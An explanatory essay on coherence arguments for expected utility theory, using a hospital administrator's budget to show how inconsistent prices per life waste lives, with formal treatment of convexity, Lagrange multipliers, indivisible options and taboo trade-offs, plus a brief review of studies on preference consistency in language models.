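# Expected utility and wasted lives: the argument that inconsistent choices cost an agent what it values

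## The hospital administrator's budget and the terms of the argument

Expected utility theory is an account of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. According to the theory, a rational agent gives every possible outcome a score, called its utility, weights each score by the outcome's probability, and takes the option with the highest total. An agent is anything that deliberates and acts, usually a person. Frank Ramsey sketched the modern approach in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the theory its axioms in 1944. It is the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, the choice of suitable means to whatever ends one has. The entry on the theory's rivals in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) groups critics' objections under infinite value, goods that are hard to compare, imprecise probabilities and risk aversion.

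One way to defend expected utility theory is to start from its axioms and ask whether they look true. Another is to start from wishes that few people would reject, such as not letting people die when the same money could have saved them, and try to show that an agent who departs from the theory gives up something it wanted. The standard example of the second approach is a hospital budget.

Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, adapted the case from a psychology experiment. A hospital administrator named Robert has $100 million to spend and a long list of options, among them these:

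| Option | Cost | Lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dialysis machine | $100,000 | 3 | about $33,000 |
| A liver transplant for Johnny, aged five | $1,000,000 | 1 | $1,000,000 |
| Training nurses in hygiene when they insert central lines (tubes into a large vein) | $10,000 | 100 (expected) | $100 |

The figures are invented. Robert is assumed to care only about how many people live, not about money, and to care about each person equally.

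Suppose Robert spends $1 million on the liver, saving one person, and turns down ten dialysis machines that would have saved three people each for the same total price. Someone willing to pay $1 million to save a life should also be willing to buy the machines, which save lives for less than $34,000 each, so no single price per life fits both decisions. With some provisos about options too large to fit the budget, one can prove that an administrator whose choices fit no consistent price could always have saved more people with the same money.

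Economists call the thirty lives the opportunity cost of the transplant. Eckermann (2024), in *Aligning opportunity cost and net benefit criteria*, defines the term for a health system on a fixed budget as the forgone value of the best alternative use of the resources. If a hospital pays for a new drug by closing a mediocre programme, it loses what that programme achieved, but the opportunity cost of the drug is what the money would have achieved in its best alternative use. Opportunity cost also explains how Robert can be indifferent to money and still have to count it, since a dollar spent on one patient cannot go to another.

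Robert's plan is also dominated. *There are no coherence theorems*, a critique of this whole line of argument, defines a strategy as dominated when some other available strategy is better in at least one respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Domination is a stronger charge than ordinary bad judgement because it requires no weighing of one good against another. A critic can point to the thirty lives and appeal only to Robert's stated aim, without arguing that dialysis patients matter more than transplant patients. The charge depends on that aim correctly describing what Robert cares about. If Robert also cared about Johnny in particular, the machines would be worse in one respect, and the transplant would no longer be dominated.

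### Paying to go in a circle

The simplest case of self-defeating choice is a set of circular preferences. Yudkowsky imagines a diner who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. Each preference is an ordinary matter of taste, but no scores can represent all three, because onion would have to score higher than pineapple, pineapple higher than mushroom, and mushroom higher than onion.

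The diner is about to get a mushroom slice, and pays a penny to have pineapple instead. The diner then accepts two free swaps, first from pineapple to onion and then from onion back to mushroom, and ends up with the original slice and one penny less. Keeping the first slice would have been better in one respect and worse in none, so the trades were a dominated strategy. Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) traces an early version to Donald Davidson and colleagues in 1955. *Optimized agent appears coherent* retells a variant from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, in which a traveller with circular preferences among Berkeley, San Francisco and San Jose pays $50 for each of three taxi rides and ends up back in the starting city, $150 poorer.

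As it stands, the pizza story works only on a diner who never looks ahead, as the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out. A diner who knows all three offers in advance can reason backwards from the last one: "If I have onion at the end, I will swap it for mushroom. So taking the onion means finishing with mushroom, and I like pineapple better than that." This diner pays the penny for pineapple and refuses the onion, which makes it a good trade.

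A different order of offers catches even the foresighted diner. Say the diner can have an onion slice for free by waiting through three choices, and knows what all of them will be:

1. Pay a penny for the onion slice now and finish, or wait.
2. Take pineapple and finish, or wait.
3. Take onion or take mushroom.

At the last choice, the diner would take mushroom over onion. At the middle choice, waiting would lead to mushroom, so the diner would take pineapple instead. At the first choice, waiting would therefore lead to pineapple, so the diner pays a penny for onion. Onion was available for free at the last choice, but foresight doesn't help the diner get it, because they can't rely on their own later choices. The loss could equally be the time spent moving slices around instead of a penny. The example shows that circular preferences can lead an agent to a dominated result even when the agent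 foresees all of its later choices.

The argument does not show which topping is best. Three toppings can be ranked in six ways, or more if ties are allowed, and any of these rankings would have prevented the diner's loss.

### What the theory is meant to protect

The wishes behind these stories are the theory's intuitive desiderata, plain requirements that a person can accept without having heard of utility:

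- No lives lost for nothing. If the same money could save more people, and nothing else the agent values would suffer, the agent should not leave them to die.
- No paying to go in circles. An agent should not spend money, or time, to arrive back where it started.
- No accepting a certain loss. An agent should not agree to a deal, or a set of deals, that leaves it worse off however events turn out.

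Yudkowsky illustrates the last of these with someone who thinks a coin has a 60% chance of heads and a 70% chance of tails. Suppose this person can trade one apple now for a bet that pays 0.8 apples if the coin lands heads and 0.8 apples if it lands tails. They value the bet at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples, so they accept, and they are certain to lose a fifth of an apple. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book.

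### Utility and expected utility

A utility function represents an agent's preferences by assigning higher numbers to outcomes the agent prefers. These numbers need not correspond to a feeling or to any quantity in the agent's head. Even if Robert found it unthinkable to put a figure on a life, and simply rearranged the budget until no further change would save more lives, an observer could still describe the finished budget with a price per life.

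Numbers that only rank outcomes are enough for choosing among guaranteed outcomes, but comparing gambles requires the gaps between the numbers to be meaningful too. In an example from the encyclopedia's entry, one coin flip is between outcomes scored 2 and 4, and another is between outcomes scored 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first flip looks better. Raising the 5 to 10 doesn't change the ranking of the four outcomes, but the averages become 3 and 5, so the second flip now looks better.

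Ramsey, and later von Neumann and Morgenstern, used gambles to measure the gaps between options. If someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam, we can give Amsterdam a score of 0 and Cardiff a score of 1. Bangkok's score is then the chance of Cardiff in the lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam that this person likes exactly as much as a sure trip to Bangkok. If that chance is three-quarters, Bangkok gets ¾. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit for temperature. Scores of 1 for Amsterdam, 4 for Bangkok and 5 for Cardiff represent the same preferences equally well, since Bangkok is still three-quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff.

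The expected utility of an act is the sum, over its possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its utility:

EU(A) = p₁ × u(O₁) + p₂ × u(O₂) + … + pₙ × u(Oₙ)

Here O₁ to Oₙ are the act's possible outcomes, p₁ to pₙ are their probabilities, and u is the utility function. Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, considers someone deciding whether to spend a year living on a boat that has a 50% chance of being seaworthy. A year on the boat has utility 200 if it is seaworthy and 20 if it is not, while a year at home has utility 100 either way. The expected utility of living on the boat is 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110, compared with 100 for staying home, so according to the theory the person should choose the boat.

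The 100 lives that Robert's table lists for hygiene training is already an expected value, and the actual number might turn out to be 60 or 150. Ranking the training by cost per life assumes that an expected life saved is worth as much as a certain one, and many people would want to see that assumption defended.

### The argument in steps

With these terms in hand, the general argument runs as follows. Each step needs support from outside itself.

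1. The agent values something, and would rather have more of it than less. To apply this to a real person, one needs some way to tell what the person values from what the person does by mistake.
2. The agent's choices fit no consistent valuation: no set of relative values (and, where there is risk, of probabilities) makes sense of them all. This is partly a question of fact. For hospitals and safety agencies, the evidence lies in what they spend to save a life.
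3. Therefore some other available plan would give the agent more of what it values and less of nothing. For a fixed budget with known results, this calls for a proof about prices. For uncertain results it calls for something more general, and here the argument's defenders appeal to the coherence theorems, which connect consistent preferences with axioms or with the avoidance of dominated choices.
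4. Therefore the agent has reason to choose as expected utility theory prescribes. This needs an account of why an agent with limited time and computing power should care about a standard it cannot fully meet.

Writers often compress all this into one sentence. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) states that an entity whose preferences violate the axioms "is susceptible to losing things that it values". "Susceptible" fits the pizza eater, who loses a penny only if somebody makes the right offers in the right order. Robert's position is worse because when a hospital has spent its budget inconsistently, people it could have saved have already died, even if nobody tried to exploit it.

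### Advice, description and prediction

"Agents maximise expected utility" can be advice, a description of how people behave, or a prediction about what very capable agents will be like. These claims rest on different evidence, but they are easy to confuse in discussions of coherence.

As advice, the claim is about how one ought to choose. Thoma further distinguishes a standard for judging choices from a procedure for making them. A person can make a choice that meets the standard without calculating expected utilities, and someone who is bad at estimating them may come closer to the standard by following a rule of thumb.

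The claim is often false as a description of people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Expected Utility* acknowledges that the theory predicts wrongly in many real-life situations, and adds that this does not settle how people should decide. If anything, the advice presupposes these failures, since there would be little point in urging Robert to be consistent if administrators always were.

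The prediction is that sufficiently capable agents will come to look coherent. *Optimized agent appears coherent* argues that a process strong enough to produce a very capable agent, whether training, natural selection or the agent's own efforts to improve, should also remove easily avoidable waste such as circular taxi rides. Yudkowsky's essay ends with both the advice and the prediction, but the advice could be right even if the prediction is wrong, since an agent might be rationally required to be coherent and fail to be. AI Impacts infers from the argument only that there is some pressure towards coherence in advanced AI, not that advanced AI will become coherent.

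Tests on language models that bear on the prediction have given mixed results. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models choose between pairs of tasks and then start work on the one they chose. Loops in preference became rarer as the models became more capable. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) also reports few loops, with transitivity scores from 0.957 to a perfect 1.000. However, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, found frequent inconsistency of another kind. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 statements, from least to most attractive, and compared every version with the same 30 alternatives. A coherent chooser should never pick a statement less often after it has improved. GPT-5.4 met that condition in 41% of cases without step-by-step reasoning and 59% with it, while a smaller model in the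 same family reached 74% with reasoning. The test is strict, since one small dip across the seven versions counts as a failure. It probably also detects inconsistencies between similar options that a search for loops among very different options would miss. More capable models therefore seem to avoid simple loops, but it is much less clear that capability alone brings the finer consistency that a utility function requires.

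### What the theory leaves open

Expected utility theory rules out certain combinations of preferences but does not restrict their content. As Thoma notes, this makes it at best an incomplete theory of practical rationality for anyone who thinks that some ends are irrational in themselves. An administrator who cared only about the hospital's reputation could satisfy the theory perfectly.

Expected utility theory is also distinct from utilitarianism, despite the shared word. Utilitarianism is a moral view on which everyone's welfare counts equally and the right act produces the greatest total. In expected utility theory, a utility function represents one agent's preferences, selfish or generous. Its zero point and unit are arbitrary, so one person's utilities cannot be meaningfully added to another's without further assumptions. The thirty-to-one comparison depends on Robert's equal concern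 for every patient, which is a stipulation about him and not a consequence of the theory.

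## Why saving the most lives requires a consistent price per life

Yudkowsky admits in a footnote to *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* that nothing in the essay would count as a proof among mathematicians. But the claim that inconsistent prices waste lives has a short proof, as long as Robert can fund options in part. If he must fund each option fully or not at all, the claim is only approximately true.

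### Moving a small sum

Suppose that Robert can partly fund any option, and that a given fraction of its full cost saves the same fraction of the lives. This would not work for a single liver transplant, so it helps to think of the options as programmes that can treat more patients or fewer.

Take a programme that receives money and costs p dollars per life, and another that has room for more money and costs q dollars per life, where q is less than p. If Robert moves a small sum s from the dearer programme to the cheaper one, he loses s/p lives and gains s/q. The net gain is

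s × (1/q − 1/p)

which is positive whenever q is less than p. In Robert's hospital, every $1 million he moves from transplants to dialysis loses one life and saves thirty.

Such a move doesn't change total spending, so an allocation that still allows one is not the best. In the best allocation, therefore, no funded programme costs more per life than one that could use more money. Robert can list the programmes in order of cost per life, lowest first, and fund each in turn until the money runs out. The cost per life at that point is the cut-off price. Conversely, any plan that follows a cut-off price and spends the whole budget saves as many people as possible. Any other plan would have to move money from programmes at or below the cut-off to programmes at or above it, which cannot save more lives.

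Weinstein and Zeckhauser (1973), in *Critical Ratios and Efficient Allocation*, work through a case with five projects and a budget of 70. Their units are abstract. With benefits read as lives and costs as millions of dollars, the best plan looks like this:

| Project | Full cost | Lives saved | Cost per life | Share funded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $10 million | 40 | $250,000 | all |
| 3 | $40 million | 100 | $400,000 | all |
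| 2 | $30 million | 60 | $500,000 | two-thirds |
| 1 | $20 million | 20 | $1,000,000 | none |
| 5 | $40 million | 30 | about $1,333,000 | none |

The plan saves 40 + 100 + 40 = 180 people, and the cut-off is $500,000 per life.

To get this result, Robert needs a price per life that is consistent and also matches his budget. If he refused to pay more than $300,000 per life, he would fund project 4, save 40 people and leave $60 million in the bank. Those choices would fit a consistent price, and might be defensible if he had other uses for the money, but he has none. If he approved anything under $1.5 million per life, all five projects would pass. Together they cost twice his budget, so he would need some other way to choose among them. He might then fund project 5, project 1 and a third of project 2, spending the full $70 million to save 70 people.

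Culyer (2015), in *Cost-Effectiveness Thresholds in Health Care*, pictures treatments as books on a shelf, from tallest to shortest. A book's height is the health it produces per dollar, and its thickness is its cost. A health service buys from the tall end until the money runs out, and the last book it buys sets the threshold. With a larger budget, it reaches shorter books and pays more for each extra unit of health. Culyer points out that a health service can therefore sometimes improve its patients' health by withdrawing a treatment that works, if the money would do more elsewhere.

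### The value of the last dollar

If Robert had another $1 million in the five-project case, he would spend it on project 2 and save two more people. If he had $1 million less, he would have to cut project 2, and two more people would die. The opportunity cost of the last dollar in his budget is therefore two lives per million dollars.

Mathematicians obtain the same number as a Lagrange multiplier, a device for turning a problem with a limit into one without. Let bᵢ be the lives that option i saves at full funding, cᵢ its full cost and xᵢ the fraction of it that Robert funds. He wants the largest total of bᵢxᵢ that keeps the total of cᵢxᵢ within the budget. The method removes the budget and charges him for money instead, so that he maximises

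Σ bᵢxᵢ − λ Σ cᵢxᵢ

where the multiplier λ (lambda) is a number of lives per dollar. Each option now contributes a separate term, (bᵢ − λcᵢ)xᵢ, and Robert can judge it without looking at the others. He funds the option if bᵢ is greater than λcᵢ, or in other words if it costs less than 1/λ dollars per life. At two lives per million dollars, projects 4 and 3 each come out 20 lives ahead, project 2 breaks even, and projects 1 and 5 fall short by 20 and 50. The charge settles every decision except how much of project 2 to fund, which depends on what is left in the budget.

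Weinstein and Zeckhauser observe that λ can be interpreted as the cut-off, as the weight on money in the problem without a budget, and as the "shadow price" of the budget, the amount by which the total would rise if the limit were one dollar higher.

In this method, Robert's charge for spending money is a number of lives. If the budget grew beyond $140 million, enough to fund all five projects, λ would drop to zero and Robert would have no reason to want another dollar.

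A hospital that has allocated its budget badly has no single opportunity cost of this kind, because cutting a dollar from transplants loses far fewer lives than cutting a dollar from hygiene training. For new treatments in such a hospital, Culyer recommends a "second-best" threshold, based on the health that patients will lose when managers cut existing treatments to fund the new one. That loss is usually smaller than in a well-run system, because some existing treatments do little good for their cost. It is therefore not an opportunity cost in Eckermann's sense.

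The proof also assumed that each programme's cost per life stays the same however large the programme gets. Elbasha and Messonnier, in *Cost-effectiveness analysis and health care resource allocation*, argue that health programmes often violate this assumption, and show that the usual rules based on cost-effectiveness ratios are then no longer optimal. Diminishing returns are easy to handle by comparing the cut-off with the cost of the last lives saved instead of the average cost. If the first $1 million of a screening programme saves ten people and the second saves two, the average cost is about $167,000 per life, but the last two lives cost $500,000 each. Increasing returns are harder to handle. If a new surgical unit saves nobody until it has $5 million, moving a small sum into it achieves nothing, even when moving the full $5 million would be an excellent use of the money.

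### Old people and children

Robert may value some lives more than others. In a variation of the example in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, he considers one ten-year-old's life equal to five seventy-year-olds' lives, and moves $100,000 from saving eight old people to saving two children. Six fewer people are saved, but this is not evidence of a mistake, because Robert is no longer trying to save as many lives as possible.

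Suppose, though, that in two other decisions he gives up one child to save two old people:

| Decision | Old people | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Give up 8 old people for 2 children | −8 | +2 |
| Give up 1 child for 2 old people | +2 | −1 |
| Give up 1 child for 2 old people again | +2 | −1 |
| Net result | −4 | 0 |

On net, four more old people die and no more children are saved. Giving up eight old people for two children makes sense only if a child is worth at least four old people, and giving up a child for two old people makes sense only if a child is worth at most two. No exchange rate fits both choices. The plan is worse than an available alternative however Robert weighs age, provided he places some value on old people's lives.

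The decisions can also be simultaneous. Suppose a cardiac ward can use its budget to save either eight old people or two children, and a respiratory ward can use its budget to save either four old people or two children. If Robert has the cardiac ward treat children and the respiratory ward treat old people, the hospital saves two children and four old people. If the wards switch roles, it saves two children and eight old people for the same money. This is an example of comparative advantage, the principle that each producer should specialise in whatever it gives up least to make. Weinstein and Zeckhauser describe their problem of dividing goods efficiently as a variant of this principle.

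Yudkowsky makes the same argument with fruit, so that deaths don't distract from it. Alice starts with eight apples and one orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She finishes with five apples and one orange. If she had refused every trade, she would have three more apples.

Suppose Robert saves one child instead of m old people in each trade he makes in one place, and n old people instead of one child in each trade he makes in another. If m is larger than n, he could reverse equal numbers of both trades and save m − n more old people for each pair reversed, without losing any children. If m is no larger than n, any exchange rate from m to n old people per child fits both decisions.

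With a third kind of life, the exchange rates also have to agree with one another. Suppose Robert will always exchange one child for five seventy-year-olds, six seventy-year-olds for three fifty-year-olds, and three fifty-year-olds for one child. Each rate might look reasonable by itself, but if he makes all three exchanges, he is back where he started except that one seventy-year-old has died. In their version with several categories, Weinstein and Zeckhauser compare the rates to exchange rates between countries, which have to adjust until the market clears.

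### The general result

The examples with two and three kinds of life are special cases of a theorem that covers any number of kinds. We can describe each plan Robert could carry out by listing how many children, fifty-year-olds and seventy-year-olds it saves. We can then give each kind of life a weight, and score a plan by multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results.

One half of the theorem is that a plan with the highest score is never dominated, provided every weight is greater than zero. Grasmair's *Multicriteria Optimisation, a Primer* (2024) gives the short proof. If another available plan saved at least as many people of every kind and more of at least one kind, it would have a higher score, so the original plan's score could not be the highest. The result holds for any set of options, including all-or-nothing ones.

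The other half goes from undominated plans to weights, and it requires the set of achievable outcomes to be convex. A set is convex if it contains every blend of any two of its members. For example, if Robert could achieve either of two results, he could also achieve the result halfway between them. Divisible programmes with constant or diminishing returns meet this condition. When the set is convex, every undominated plan has the highest score for some choice of weights, with none negative and at least one positive.

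A graph with children saved on one axis and old people saved on the other shows why. The achievable plans fill a region, and an undominated plan such as Robert's lies on its upper-right edge. Plans that would save more children and more old people than Robert's lie above and to the right of his, outside the region. Because the region is convex, some straight line through Robert's plan has every achievable plan on or below it and every plan that would save more of both groups above it. The slope of the line is an exchange rate between children and old people, and at that rate no achievable plan beats Robert's. With three kinds of life the line becomes a plane, and with more it becomes a hyperplane. Mathematicians call it a supporting hyperplane because it touches the region without cutting through it.

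Grasmair proves the result for smooth functions using Gordan's theorem, which implies that exactly one of two things is true of any plan. Either some small change would improve every total at once, or there are weights under which the gains and losses from every small change cancel out. Robert's transfer of $1 million from transplants to dialysis is a simple example of such a change, and a cut-off price is a simple example of such weights. *The Fundamental Theorem of Asset Pricing* explains a parallel result in finance, where either some weighting of possible outcomes accounts for the prices of a set of bets or a trader can make a riskless profit.

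The theorem requires slightly less than convexity. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026), a paper on engineering design, states it for sets that become convex once one adds every outcome worse than an achievable one, so dents in the wasteful part of the region don't affect the result.

The two halves are not exact converses, because the weights in the second may include zeros. Suppose the edge of the region is a quarter circle, running from 100 children and no old people to 100 old people and no children. Near the all-children end, Robert could save the first few old people and still save almost as many children, so any positive weight on old people would lead him to do it. The plan that saves 100 children therefore wastes nothing, but it is best only if old people have a weight of zero. With that weight, a wasteful plan can also count as best,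 since letting old people die for no reason would score as high as saving them. The problem disappears when Robert has a finite list of divisible programmes with constant returns. The edge then consists of straight segments and flat faces, and every undominated plan is best under some set of strictly positive weights.

Managers can miss waste if they apply the theorem to one department at a time. The cardiac and respiratory wards each waste nothing on their own, because each saves as many children or as many old people as its budget allows. The waste appears only in their combined results. When every department's options are convex, the hospital's combined plan can be undominated only if a single set of weights makes every department's choice optimal.

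### Options that come whole

Many of a hospital's choices are all-or-nothing. Suppose Robert has $10 million and three options that he cannot divide:

| Option | Cost | Lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $6 million | 13 | about $462,000 |
| B | $5 million | 10 | $500,000 |
| C | $5 million | 10 | $500,000 |

Robert can afford A alone, or B and C together, but not A with either of the others. He saves the most people, 20, by choosing B and C. Yet A costs less per life than either of them, so any price per life high enough to justify B and C would also justify A. No single price per life is therefore consistent with the choice that saves the most people.

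*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* allows for options that can only be bought whole. In one example, Robert has $4 million left and cannot afford to save 15 people for $5 million, so he saves 8 people for $4 million. Yudkowsky argues that Robert still acts as if he had a consistent price, because he buys the best options he can afford. But that defence does not cover options A, B and C. If he bought the best option he could afford, he would start with A, have $4 million left that he could not spend, and save 13 people instead of 20.

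The method of multipliers shows how a budget can have no matching price per life. Hugh Everett extended the method to arbitrary sets of options in *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources* (1963). Brooks and Geoffrion (1966), in *Finding Everett's Lagrange Multipliers by Linear Programming*, restate his main theorem: any choice that maximises value minus the charge for resources also achieves the most value possible with the resources it uses. If Robert raises the price he is willing to pay per life, he spends nothing until about $462,000, when he buys A for $6 million. At $500,000 he becomes indifferent about B and C, and above that price he buys all three for $16 million. Each of these purchases saves as many people as possible for its cost, but none costs exactly $10 million. Everett called the method "fail-safe" because any solution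 it finds is a true one, though it may not find any. Brooks and Geoffrion add that for many practical problems no suitable multiplier exists.

Robert's choice of B and C is still coherent, because it maximizes a utility function equal to the number of people saved. The lack of a consistent price per life indicates waste only when the options are divisible or small, so an auditor who finds inconsistent prices has to check the size of the options before blaming the administrator.

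Lumpiness can also leave Robert without an exchange rate between kinds of life. Suppose he has three plans, which would save ten children, ten old people, or four of each. Neither of the first two plans dominates the mixed plan, since each saves none of one group. But no weighting of the two groups ranks the mixed plan first. With equal weights it scores 8 against 10 for each of the others, and giving one group more weight favours the plan that saves only that group. Specialists call such a plan "unsupported". *ParetoChat* (2026), a paper on software for weighing several goals at once, warns that methods based on weighted sums can miss these plans when the options are discrete. An administrator might well choose the mixed plan out of fairness, and a different kind of utility function would represent that choice, such as the number saved in whichever group fares worse.

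Tossing a coin between the two extreme plans might restore convexity, since it would save five children and five old people on average. Weinstein and Zeckhauser allow lotteries for dividing goods between people, but they consider them clearly inappropriate for choosing public projects and assume that projects are divisible instead. A lottery would also beg the question here, because preferring an average of five and five to a certain four and four already assumes a view about risk.

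### Why small options cause little trouble

If A, B and C were divisible, Robert would buy all of A and four-fifths of B, and save 13 + 8 = 21 people. The best all-or-nothing plan, buying B and C, saves 20. The difference of one life comes from passing over A. At the cut-off of two lives per million dollars, the $6 million for A should save 12 people, but A would have saved 13. B and C save exactly what their cost should save at that rate, and no money is left over.

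The same accounting works for any list of options. A plan can fall short of the divisible ideal by skipping options that beat the cut-off, funding options that fall below it, or leaving money unspent. The lives lost in these three ways add up exactly to the shortfall.

Now suppose that no option costs more than 1% of the budget, and that Robert cannot afford them all. He buys whole options in order of cost per life, starting with the lowest, and stops at the first one he cannot afford. If options could be divided, the best plan would buy everything he bought plus part of that next option. That part costs less than 1% of the budget and saves the fewest lives per dollar of anything in the plan, so it accounts for less than 1% of the lives the plan saves. Robert therefore saves more than 99% of the people that any plan could have saved.

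This also limits how far the best plan can depart from a single price. The best plan saves at least as many lives as the one Robert gets by working down the list, so its total loss from ignoring the cut-off must also be under 1% of the lives in the ideal plan. If options cost 10% of the budget, the limit is 10%. Brooks and Geoffrion reach a similar conclusion for multipliers in general, finding that the method gives good approximate solutions when the possible results lie densely enough along the edge of the region.

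A lemma of Lloyd Shapley and Jon Folkman gives a similar result for several kinds of life. Adding together many separate choices produces a nearly convex set of totals, provided the choices greatly outnumber the kinds of life. A hospital that makes hundreds of small decisions about three age groups therefore nearly meets the theorem's conditions, even if every decision is all-or-nothing.

For Robert's original budget of $100 million, then, lumpiness is a poor excuse for an inconsistent price per life, because the transplant takes up only 1% of the budget and he could have bought ten dialysis machines for exactly the same amount. We would need spending figures to tell whether real programmes vary as widely in cost per life as Robert's do.

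### How much the proof settles

The proof shows that some price fits an efficient budget of divisible options, but there may be many. In an example from Yudkowsky's essay, Robert accepts every option under $500,000 per life and rejects every option over $600,000, and no option falls in between. Prices of $510,000 and $590,000 then fit his choices equally well. If the budget in the five-project case is exactly $80 million, projects 4, 3 and 2 use all of it, and every price from $500,000 to $1 million per life fits. Robert doesn't need to have any of these prices in mind.

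The theorem also doesn't fix the weights, so a child can count as much as one old person, or five, or fifty, as long as the same rate applies throughout the budget. In Culyer's practical example, a health service gives extra weight to health gains for patients near the end of life, so that a new drug for them passes the threshold. To be consistent, it must give the same extra weight to health gains for dying patients who already receive other treatments, including any treatment it would cut to pay for the drug.

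The weights can also change with the budget. A hospital with very little money might save only children, while a richer one might give up several children's places in a programme to reach many more old people. Each plan could be undominated for its budget, even though the exchange rates differ. But if the hospitals could pool their money, they could use that difference to save more people in one group without losing any in the other.

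The proof assumes that the number of lives each option saves is known in advance, so moving money between programmes cannot show that a life saved in expectation should count as much as a life saved for certain.

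## Telling an inconsistency from a value

The proof that inconsistent prices waste lives takes Robert's aims as given, but an administrator may also care about things other than the number of lives saved. If a hospital pays thirty times as much to save one patient as it could have paid to save another, it may have made a mistake, or it may be paying for something else it values.

### The administrator who thought too long

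In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) gave 228 people one of eight versions of a story about Robert, a manager at a major hospital, and Johnny, a five-year-old who needed a new liver. In half of the versions, the transplant would cost $1 million that the hospital could otherwise spend on better equipment and on salaries to attract talented doctors. The researchers call this a taboo trade-off, because it sets money against a sacred value, one that a community treats as beyond comparison. In the other half, Robert had one liver and two dying boys, which is a tragic trade-off because there is a sacred value on both sides. The versions also differed in whether Robert found the decision easy and made it quickly or found it hard and thought about it for a long time, and in whether he saved Johnny.

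Participants rated Robert's decision on seven-point scales, which the researchers combined into a measure of outrage:

| Robert's choice | Saved Johnny | Did not save Johnny | Decided quickly | Decided slowly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johnny or other hospital needs | 2.45 | 5.41 | 3.23 | 4.48 |
| Johnny or another boy | 3.72 | 3.81 | 4.37 | 3.18 |

People thought better of Robert for taking his time when he had to choose between two boys, but worse of him for it when he had to choose between a boy and money, even if he made the choice they approved of. When the choice involved money, outrage averaged 1.51 if he saved Johnny quickly and 3.43 if he did so after long thought. It was highest, at 5.71, when he thought for a long time and then chose the hospital's other needs. Participants in that group were also the most inclined to punish him, for example by removing him from his job.

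In the experiment, the administrator could spend the money on saving Johnny or on equipment and salaries. The story mentioned no patient who would die without the equipment and salaries, and Yudkowsky added the other patients later. The results therefore show that people condemn an administrator for weighing a child's life against money, but not that they would want him to save Johnny if they knew that thirty others would die. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people often accept a taboo trade-off once it is redescribed as routine or tragic. Adding the dialysis patients redescribes the trade-off in this way, because the choice is then between lives instead of between a life and money.

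### What the refusal could mean

Some participants may have made an error. They may have thought of the $1 million as just money and not noticed that good equipment and good doctors also keep patients alive. If so, telling them would change their minds.

Others may have been following a moral rule. In a companion experiment, Tetlock and colleagues asked student political activists about buying and selling things such as votes, organs for transplant and the right to adopt an orphan. Liberals, conservatives and socialists were outraged, while libertarians hardly minded. The three outraged groups probably hadn't all misunderstood the economics of vote-buying. The researchers suggest that some values are damaged by the very act of comparing them, so that a person who puts a price on a friendship is already less of a friend.

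A rule against pricing lives need not cause any deaths, since Robert can allocate his budget well without putting a price on a life. But if the rule also stops him from comparing departments, patients die because of it, and he needs to explain why those deaths are worth accepting. He cannot say that a life has infinite value, because that would be equally true of the lives of the patients who die. Tetlock and colleagues also note that people's choices may contradict their claims to give a sacred value infinite weight.

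The refusal could also be a signal of commitment. *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*, a 2016 paper on economic games, describes two experiments in which players could help someone without first finding out the exact cost, or without stopping to think about it. It proposes that helping in this way shows observers that the helper can be trusted. FORRT's atlas of replications lists one attempt to repeat the work, which failed. *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers* (Engeler and Raihani, 2024) did find that helpers who had not checked the cost were more trustworthy, but found only mixed evidence that observers trusted them more. The signal can also mislead, since observers overestimate how well people who judge by moral rules will treat others in games played for real money, according to *People making deontological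 judgments in the Trapdoor dilemma*.

Even a reliable signal would not apply directly to Robert, because the players ignored costs to themselves and he would be ignoring harm to other patients. Still, if people lost trust in a hospital known to put a price on its patients and stayed away, some of them would die, and Robert could reasonably count those deaths. He would then need to estimate roughly how many there would be, and to consider how much the dialysis patients would trust a hospital that had passed them over.

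### Rescuing someone with a name

The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in 1968 that people will send many donations to pay for a named child's operation, but few mourn the unnamed patients who die because a hospital is short of tax money. Many people would also spend far more to rescue a trapped miner than to prevent a future accident that would kill a miner.

This preference is easy to write into the description of outcomes. Robert can treat the death of a known patient whom the hospital turned away as worse than the death of someone nobody could have named in advance. But to justify buying the transplant at $1 million per life instead of the hygiene training at $100 per life, he would have to value an identified life at least 10,000 times as much as an unidentified one. Few people would accept that ratio once they had seen it. The preference also wouldn't justify choosing the transplant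 over the dialysis machines if the kidney patients were already on the hospital's waiting list, because they would be identified too.

Contractualism offers a better reason for favouring Johnny over the patients whom the training would save. Contractualists test a policy by the strongest complaint that any one person could make against it, and they may hold that someone facing almost certain death has a stronger complaint than someone facing a small risk. Johnny is almost certain to die without a liver, while each patient with a central line is only slightly more likely to die if the nurses go untrained. This reason concerns how much risk falls on one person, so it would apply equally to a stranger whose name nobody knew. But acting on it means accepting a hundred deaths, because the small risks add up. The charge of waste fails against an administrator who accepts such losses in every department,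 but not against one who accepts them only when the patient is in the newspapers.

### Weighting the young

Extra weight for children can be part of how an agent values outcomes, because a patient's age is a fact about who survives. The extra weight wastes nothing if the agent always trades children's lives against adults' at the same rate. But different reasons can support the same rate, and those reasons lead to different choices in other cases.

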